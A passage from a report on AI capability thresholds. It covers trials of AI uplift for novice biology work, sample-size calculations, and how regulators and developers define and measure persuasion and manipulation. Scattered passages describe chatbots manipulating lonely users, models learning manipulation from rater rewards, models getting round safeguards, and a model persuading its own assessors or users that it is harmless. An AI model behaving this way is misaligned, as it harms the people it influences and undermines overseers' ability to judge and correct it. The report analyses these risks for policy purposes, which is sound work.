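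Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure, and the uplift factor U is closer to 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' score rose from 5% to 28%, above the experts' 22%. The novices also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, by 41% to 31%, but the experts did better on one about molecular biology, by 33% to 25%.

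These are large effects, though the gains on written questions come from only ten people answering many questions each. Some participants had experience in testing language models, so they were beginners in biology but not necessarily in using AI. The advantage also disappeared on one long task for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, with participants scoring 58% without the models and 53% with them. The models might otherwise have helped mainly by finding that paper, so the measured uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group starts with.

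Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of participants with access to the models did not indicate any difficulty getting round the safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse, but a count of refused requests would be stronger evidence than a lack of complaints.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public test of physical laboratory work so far is a randomised trial of 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

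The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The researchers supplied a full laboratory and a stock list that included irrelevant materials, but gave no instructions beyond safety training and the goal of each task. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

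The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results lean slightly in the models' favour:

- In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions it was 80% against 63%, which was significant.
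- When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks put the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled model after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so its estimate deserves less weight than the main result. Even so, the most reasonable reading is that the AI models of mid-2025 helped beginners somewhat, mainly in getting started and following a routine, but did not enable many of them to complete the work.

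The trial also covered less than an attack would require. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or avoid attention. They did the tasks separately, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind.

### How many people a trial needs

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% succeed with it. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

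n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With 10% and 20%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or 196 people per group.

| Success without the model | Success with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | About 30 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
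| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

The last three rows all show a doubling of the success rate, which is harder to detect when success is rarer. The most dangerous work is usually the hardest, so the most important trials need larger numbers of participants.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which required roughly 75 people per group. The tasks proved much harder than they and their advisers expected. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial found no significant difference, but it would probably have found none even if the model had doubled the odds.

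Larger trials are expensive. The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in all. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, their time alone would cost about $450,000. A trial with two groups of 200 would need about 59,000 hours of participants' time, which would cost about $1.2 million, excluding laboratory costs.

A trial needs fewer people if it records more than success or failure. Anthropic found a significant difference between groups of 12 and six people partly because graders marked each plan in detail. Tracking progress step by step has the same benefit in laboratory trials. But someone then has to decide how much partial progress matters. A person who completes nine of ten steps has not made a virus, but may need only one more search or conversation to do so.

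### Why written scores and laboratory results differ

A model can greatly improve people's plans without having a detectable effect in a laboratory trial. Suppose 10% of beginners can produce a sound plan without a model and 40% can with one, but only 5% of those with a sound plan can carry it out in either case. The model quadruples the overall success rate, from 0.5% to 2%. In a trial with 77 people per group, researchers would expect fewer than one success without the model and one or two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

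The evidence suggests that carrying out the laboratory work is a bottleneck. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Sterile technique and judging whether cells look healthy are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. As the weeks passed, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

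Beginners also get less help from a model than its test scores would suggest. Experts write the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test in the right technical terms, whereas a novice doing an experiment has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory study, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap on a general set of written laboratory questions, where the best model scored 61% alone and novices using models scored 42%.

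Some of the difference was due to the models, which often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. Dyno's tests, which used a different kind of problem, suggest that leading models have since become much better at working with sequences. The laboratory result therefore describes the models of summer 2025 and is not an upper limit on what a beginner could do with Mythos 5.2. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

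Whether a test result shows that a model has crossed a threshold depends on the threshold's wording. A model outscoring virologists on practical questions is strong evidence of the expert-level help described in California's SB 53. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, so scores on written tests are only indirect evidence for it, and a laboratory trial is much more direct. A regulator using only the Virology Capabilities Test would have placed the models of mid-2025 above a novice threshold, but one relying on the main laboratory result would have placed them below it.

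Even the laboratory result could not have shown whether the models had crossed a legal threshold set at a doubling of novices' success. The plausible range for the ratio between the two groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes values on both sides of two. The trial would have been more useful for a threshold set at a fivefold increase, which is well above that range.

Laboratory trials are also too slow to run before every model release. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February, and by that November Anthropic was selling models several generations newer. Such trials are best used to calibrate cheaper tests. If researchers gave the same beginners a written test and then laboratory work, and repeated the study every year or so, a regulator could learn which written scores tend to go with success in the laboratory. Nobody has enough results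 yet to establish that relationship.

None of this applies to an upper tier for new biological agents, where the people getting help are already skilled. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's team exercises, which had no control group working without the model. Adding one would take a few more teams 16 hours each, and would show whether Mythos 5.2 makes specialists' plans more likely to work or only quicker to write.

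## Wording a threshold for persuasion or manipulation

Altman's example of a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" people would cover any model able to write a leaflet that persuades someone to vote or an advert that influences what they have for lunch. With biological weapons, nearly everyone agrees on what they want to prevent, so the drafter mainly has to decide how much help is too much. But persuasion can lead to good or bad results, so the drafter also has to separate the kinds worth regulating from the rest. The drafter could do this by degree (how many people change their minds, and how far), by the kind of influence, or by the harm that follows.

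**Persuasion** means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, by fair or unfair means. A threshold based only on how persuasive a model is would treat a very convincing vaccination campaign like a very convincing fraud. Most of the texts therefore go beyond persuasion and refer to **manipulation**, which is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement.

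### What makes influence manipulative

That definition combines three accounts that philosophers usually keep apart, because each covers different cases:

- **Deception:** the manipulator gives people false beliefs, or hides what the influence is for.
- **Bypassing reason:** the influence changes a decision without giving the person anything to weigh up, as when a film includes an image too brief to notice.
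- **Exploiting weakness:** the manipulator uses someone's loneliness, fear or bad habits to get a result.

None of these three definitions of manipulation works alone. Defining it by false statements is too narrow, because someone can use guilt to get their way without saying anything false. Defining it as influence that bypasses reason is too broad, because that includes slow music in a restaurant. Defining it as the use of a person's weaknesses depends on which weaknesses count, because almost any appeal to hope or fear uses one.

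Four cases show where the accounts disagree. A doctor truthfully tells a smoker that stopping now would probably add years to his life. A companion chatbot tells a lonely man every evening how clever he is, and sounds hurt when he says goodnight. A campaign correctly states that a new hospital will cost £400 million, but leaves out that the old one is unsafe. A fraudster uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandson who needs bail money.

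| Case | Deception | Bypassing reason | Exploiting weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | No | No | No, even if the patient is frightened |
| Companion chatbot | Arguably, if the user believes it is hurt | Partly | Yes |
| Campaign message | Nothing in it is false, but readers may draw a false conclusion | No | Only if the campaign picks out people with a particular fear |
| Scam | Yes | Often, by creating panic | Often |

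The doctor's influence isn't manipulation under any of the three accounts, and the scam is manipulation under at least one, but the accounts differ on the other two cases. The doctor may be the most persuasive of the four. None of the accounts requires the influence to succeed, since a clumsy scam that fools nobody is still an attempt to manipulate. A capability threshold therefore has to specify how much influence as well as what kind.

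### How existing texts draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the company's safety policy, defined its persuasion thresholds mainly by degree, grading models by the level of human persuasion they could match at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model's content could match | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
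| Medium | Typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | No human equivalent: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

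OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was High or lower. Altman thought models might reach the top of the scale early. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes him predicting that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

The scale took into account that ordinary persuasion matters when it is cheap. Suppose a canvasser earns $20 an hour, has three conversations an hour and changes one vote per 50 conversations. Each changed vote costs about $333. A model that is no more persuasive but costs five cents per conversation would change a vote for $2.50. It would be rated only Medium, so OpenAI could release it, although far more people could then afford a national campaign.

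The upper levels were vague. A country-wide change agent could be a popular health campaigner or a demagogue. A model that could persuade 60% of people to give away their savings would fall short of Critical, because 60% is not "almost anyone". OpenAI itself called the levels speculative.

Google defines its harmful manipulation level by the degree and kind of influence a model has and the harm expected to result. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the level in September 2025, and Google still called it exploratory in April 2026. A model reaches it if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among people who interact with it in particular high-stakes contexts. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

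The level does not list the high-stakes contexts or explain what makes an ability manipulative. Because it refers to interactions with the model, it also seems to exclude articles that a propagandist generates and publishes elsewhere. OpenAI's 2023 scale covered both fixed text and conversation. Google has added a lower, tracked level for biology but not for manipulation.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at large numbers of people or at the few who make especially important decisions. It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods. Because this list includes honest persuasion, the distinction between a public-health campaign and a disinformation campaign depends on the word "distortion", which the Code does not define.

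The Code does define deception, as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The hospital message could meet that definition even if every statement in it were true, provided readers reliably concluded that the old building was safe. The word "strategic", however, seems to exclude the unplanned drift in opinion that Gary Marcus warned the Senate about, although the Code lists a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive among the possible sources of risk.

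Critics wanted more specific wording. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* cited an earlier draft's phrase, "large scale harmful manipulation", as an example of ambiguity that leaves much to the developer's judgement. The final text still gives no number for a large population. European Partnership for Democracy (2025) asked for a list of concrete threats to elections, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. Such a list would give testers specific threats to test for, but it would need updating as campaigners found new methods.

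The EU AI Act also deals with manipulation in Article 5, which bans certain practices regardless of how capable the system is. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. It began as a ban on subliminal techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and covered harmful effects that nobody intended. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, set out four conditions that must all hold:

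1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

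A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Together, the two bans use all three philosophical accounts.

The scam is the clearest breach, and the European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. It also gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Flattery that only takes up a lonely man's evenings would probably not be harmful enough to be banned. The ban does not cover the doctor's advice, because it is lawful persuasion.

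The hospital message is harder to judge. The guidelines point out that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead because of its presentation. But the main harms they list are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and changing a person's vote does not obviously cause any of these. The Code's definition fits election campaigns better, because it refers to large populations and democratic processes.

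Article 5 can also apply when nobody meant to manipulate anyone. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or learns them because people rate it more highly during training when it uses them. A threshold based only on ability would miss such cases.

| Text | Degree | Kind of influence | Who is affected | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023, High | Equal to a country-wide change agent | Any | Not stated | None in the definition |
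| OpenAI 2023, Critical | Convinces almost anyone | Any | Almost anyone | Action against their natural interest |
| Google level 1 | Systematic and substantial change | Manipulative, through interaction | People in identified high-stakes contexts | Severe |
| EU Code | Significantly enhanced abilities | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Distorted behaviour or beliefs |
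| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Appreciable impairment of a decision | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Any person or group | Significant |

The texts also differ in whose susceptibility counts. OpenAI's Critical level required a model to convince nearly everyone, including sceptics. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities normally consider the average member of the group a system affects, but they can consider particular individuals if the manipulation is personalised. A test on average adults could miss a chatbot that has a disastrous effect on a few people but none on most.

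### How OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The framework had previously barred the release of any model whose persuasion risk was still High after safeguards. No level of persuasive ability has been enough to block a release under the framework since the change.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures that would replace the persuasion category. OpenAI would address persuasion through its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and continue to investigate misuse, including influence operations (covert campaigns to shape public opinion).

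In the framework, OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media came from, and its support for bills in Florida and California on labelling AI content. It also promised to keep studying how its models persuade people and form relationships with them.

OpenAI's formal reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The new version tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, and OpenAI did not say which of them persuasion fails.

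OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category either, its label for abilities that don't yet meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The 2023 framework placed tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. The new one mentions social engineering in the Research Category for long-range autonomy, and deception in the one for attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards.

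### Persuasion against the five criteria

The criteria are easier to apply to particular scenarios than to persuasion in general. In one scenario, a group uses a model to hold millions of private conversations before a close election and changes the result. In another, the group uses the model to convince depositors that several sound banks are about to fail, and the depositors' withdrawals make the banks fail.

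**Plausible** means that someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm. Both scenarios provide one, though the election would lead to severe harm only if the new government then did something like start a war or wreck the economy. The criterion requires only a possible path, so persuasion probably meets it.

**Measurable** means that tests can closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure how far a model changes people's views in a conversation, but an election result also depends on how many voters the group using the model reaches and what its opponents do. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an anonymous AI safety researcher who defended removing persuasion from the framework, partly because it is hard to evaluate before release. This is a real weakness, but biological tests share it, because laboratory trials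 with harmless viruses also differ from an attack.

**Severe** means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A large enough banking crisis could cause that much damage. A stolen election might meet neither condition, since the loss of democratic government does not count in itself. But this definition alone can't explain why persuasion was removed, because OpenAI's 2023 policy included persuasion and had a similar definition, which covered hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people.

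**Net new** means that people could not have produced the outcome with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same actors. Propaganda and rumours about banks are old, but private conversation on a national scale is newer. A million 20-minute conversations would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 170 full-time staff. A government could have hired that many people in 2021, but a group of five could not. The election scenario therefore meets this criterion for small groups, while the bank scenario barely meets it.

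A harm is **instantaneous or irremediable** if people feel it immediately or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. A bank run happens fast enough to meet this criterion. Election interference usually takes weeks or months, and courts, journalists and later elections may correct some of the damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found that only this criterion could technically explain the exclusion.

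OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion was defensible, because a single risk has to meet all five criteria. The election scenario is slow and hard to measure, and the bank scenario is not very new. But this does not explain why OpenAI didn't make persuasion a Research Category. It moved nuclear and radiological risks into that category, even though it accepted that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

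thezvi objects that people might be unable to undo the effects of persuasion because the model has persuaded them not to. Someone whom a model has convinced that an election was fair, or that the model itself is harmless, will not ask for a remedy. A sufficiently persuasive model could therefore cause irremediable harm even if a remedy existed in theory. thezvi expects this problem to start well below the old Critical level.

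This is the best argument for restoring the category, but it holds only if the model reaches the people who could stop it and few of them hear from anyone else. That is less likely in a country with a free press and rival parties than in a small organisation whose staff consult the same model all day.

Other critics told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had underestimated the risk to particular groups. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, argued that persuasion may be an existential danger to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. OpenAI's criteria would exclude much of this harm because they require thousands of deaths or injuries, or enormous economic damage.

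Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought OpenAI's change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models get closer to posing it. Her concern applies to how OpenAI made the change, even if its criteria are sound. A company that sets its own thresholds can remove one before a model reaches it, which it could not do with a threshold set by law.

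### Monitoring after release

OpenAI now has to address manipulation again, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that developers following the EU Code must always assess. In its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess it. It argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before it.

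OpenAI's wording is also slightly narrower than the Code's. It refers to the distortion of human behaviour, while the Code refers to "behaviour or beliefs". The difference may not matter much, since OpenAI's examples include campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

The argument for monitoring is strongest for influence operations. A paragraph criticising a tax may be harmless when a candidate asks for it, but part of a deception when one person requests 5,000 versions for 5,000 invented voters. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so no test before release could provide the evidence a developer gets from seeing the pattern of requests.

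Monitoring has three gaps, however:

- The developer can't monitor a model once people have downloaded its weights.
- It may act too late. If a campaign runs for ten days before an election and investigators need three weeks to identify it, closing the accounts will not change the result.
- It works poorly when the model itself is the source of the influence. Users who gradually adopt a chatbot's opinions have no reason to report it, and each conversation may look normal.

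The Code requires measurable capability tiers for manipulation, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's published framework has such tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. The published framework is a summary, so the full version may include manipulation tiers.

### The case for a threshold and the case against

A threshold based on ability would make developers test for persuasion or manipulation before release. That matters most when they plan to publish the weights, since testing beforehand is then the last chance to prevent misuse. Early testing also matters for models that only a company's own staff use, because if a model became persuasive enough to influence the people assessing it, their later judgements would be less reliable.

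Part of the case against is that the harm comes more slowly. Google cites this, and the possibility of social defences, as reasons not to recommend very costly protection for the weights of a manipulative model. People can hear the other side's arguments, learn to distrust unexpected calls and look for labels on AI-generated media. They can't protect themselves from an epidemic in these ways. But these defences work best against public messages such as adverts, because a fact-checker can't answer a million different private conversations.

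A limit on persuasive ability also raises a free-expression problem that a limit on help with weapons largely avoids. The hospital message is one-sided, but so is most campaigning, and people in a democracy are generally free to campaign that way. If a regulator could restrict a tool because it made political arguments too convincing, a government could use that power against its opponents. The risk is smaller if the rule covers deception and hidden targeting, whatever opinion the message supports, but not open persuasion.

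Persuasion also has many ordinary uses. Teachers, therapists, negotiators and charities try to change what people think or do. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A model trained to be unpersuasive would be worse at such conversations, and probably worse at explaining anything.

Safeguards against manipulation are harder to design than those for biology. A developer can block requests about enhancing dangerous viruses and leave most science untouched. Persuasion can't be filtered by subject in the same way, because a message about vaccines, pensions or love may be honest or manipulative. A persuasion threshold would therefore need different duties, such as making the model disclose that it is an AI, limiting the use of personal data to tailor messages, and watching for networks of fake accounts.

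These objections are strong against a threshold in Altman's words, but weaker against a narrow one. A drafter could cover models that, by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness in conversation, lead substantially more of them to make a seriously harmful decision than a skilled human could. That wording would leave out the doctor and, usually, the campaign message. It would cover the scam if the model were good enough at it, and the companion chatbot if the harm were serious.

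The drafter could replace the list of methods with a test of whether people would still stand by their decision once they learned how the model had influenced them. The smoker would, but the grandmother who paid the bail money would not. The lonely man might keep talking to his chatbot even then, which could mean either that he chose freely or that the manipulation worked.

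## Measuring persuasion and manipulation

The narrow threshold for manipulation compares a model's influence with a skilled human's, and testers can measure the difference directly by having people talk to both. A persuasion trial needs no laboratory and takes each participant about 15 minutes, so researchers have run trials with tens of thousands of people. But the trials mostly measure effects on opinions and on small sums of money, because nobody can ethically talk participants into serious harm.

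### How a trial works

Most trials follow the same steps:

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each person at random to a model that will try to persuade them or to a comparison group.
3. The participant and the model exchange several messages.
4. Participants rate the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, usually after adjusting for where people started.
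5. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask the same people again.

A model's measured persuasive effect depends on what the comparison group receives. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared people who had a persuasive conversation with people who did not. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their comparison group cards that argued for one side, so their results show how much more persuasive a model is than one-sided reading. A model that was only as persuasive as the cards would score zero on this second measure, even if it changed many people's minds.

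As with laboratory trials, smaller effects take more people to detect. For an average rating, with the same 5% significance level and 80% power, each group needs approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

where s is the standard deviation of belief change and d is the difference to detect. If s is 25 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4, or 2,450 people per group. A 10-point difference takes only 98.

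The follow-up needs many more participants than the initial measurement, because effects shrink. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an initial effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 after five to ten months. With the same standard deviation, detecting the initial effect would take about 60 people per group, while detecting the later one would take about 2,700. If half the participants failed to return, the researchers would have to start with 5,400 per group.

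### Attitudes, actions and votes

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign a petition as well as agree with it. Models talked to 14,779 British adults for about seven minutes each about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

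Talking to a model raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. The model changed attitudes mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, but it increased signing mainly among people who had.

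Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is sensible, but the lack of correlation between the two is based on only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. The eight strategies also differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. A threshold meant to prevent harmful actions should still use a test that measures actions.

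Votes are harder to study because ballots are secret, so researchers have to rely on what people say. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The website The Doctor Will See You Now reports the changes on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about ten points. About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

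These figures measure movement on the scale, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 still prefers the same candidate.

### Why a compute filter misses persuasive models

The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in Science, are the best evidence on what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, which ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to the largest then on sale.

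Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated training compute and different later training were 3.5 points apart. At the rate of gain from compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much of it to add 3.5 points through size alone. Prompting also had an effect. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as it could.

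The American threshold of 10^26 operations would have selected the wrong models:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7 × 10^23 | No | About 6 |
| The same model, with a second model choosing its replies | 7 × 10^23 | No | About 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 4 × 10^25 | No | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 4 × 10^25 | No | 11.8 |
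| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | 9.1 |

The most persuasive model in the table falls below the compute threshold, while two less persuasive models exceed it. Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations would cover GPT-4o but not the small Llama model.

The small model in the second row relied on a large one to choose its replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 replies and the GPT-4o version picked one. The combination matched the older GPT-4o, but the small model had not become more persuasive by itself. Training the small model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain.

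Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, made small models more persuasive using reinforcement learning in settings built from records of people persuading each other. Those gains may not carry over to live conversations. Even so, someone with modest resources could probably make a small model much more persuasive without coming near a compute threshold.

Personal data seems to matter less than many people feared. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people argued an assigned side of an issue for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents knew the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when debating GPT-4 with this information than when debating a human without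 it. Salvi and colleagues also describe GPT-4 as more persuasive 64% of the time, leaving out ties (1.81 ÷ 2.81), which doesn't mean that it changed 64% of people's minds.

Without the personal data, GPT-4 was not significantly better than a human. The original article also said that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected probability of seeing such a difference by chance is 7%, just above the usual 5% limit. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat ordinary people, but not that the data improved its performance.

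Other evidence suggests that data about the person adds little to persuasion. In the 2025 trials, three ways of tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the 2025 trials, however, which carry more weight because they were larger, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A drafter who relied on personalised targeting, one of the methods named in the EU Code, would miss much of what makes these models persuasive.

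### Facts persuade, whether or not they are true

Models persuade mainly by making many factual claims. In the 2025 trials, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Facts persuaded people more than storytelling, appeals to their moral values, or a canvassing technique that draws out their own experiences.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the models' roughly 467,000 claims to be accurate, meaning more true than false. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

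The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes claims faster than it can support them probably just makes more mistakes. In the later trials against experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied.

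This complicates a threshold based on deception. A model could be extremely persuasive while saying only true things, and a law against false statements might not make it much less persuasive. A regulator would have to measure accuracy separately, because neither a persuasion score nor listeners' suspicions would show how much of what the model said was false.

### Models against skilled persuaders

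Comparing a model with members of the public sets a low baseline. In the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger opponents, including four world debating champions, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
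|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but this could be due to chance. Of the people who opposed the statement at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. This figure is more useful for a legal threshold than an average shift because it counts people who changed sides.

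The models' lead depended on how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. So the same model can be above or below a threshold of "more persuasive than an expert", depending on the settings. A test would have to use the fastest and longest replies possible with either the developer's product or downloaded weights.

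A final experiment compared the models with professional fundraisers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a model gave 21p more than people who had a neutral conversation, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7p more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of fundraising conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

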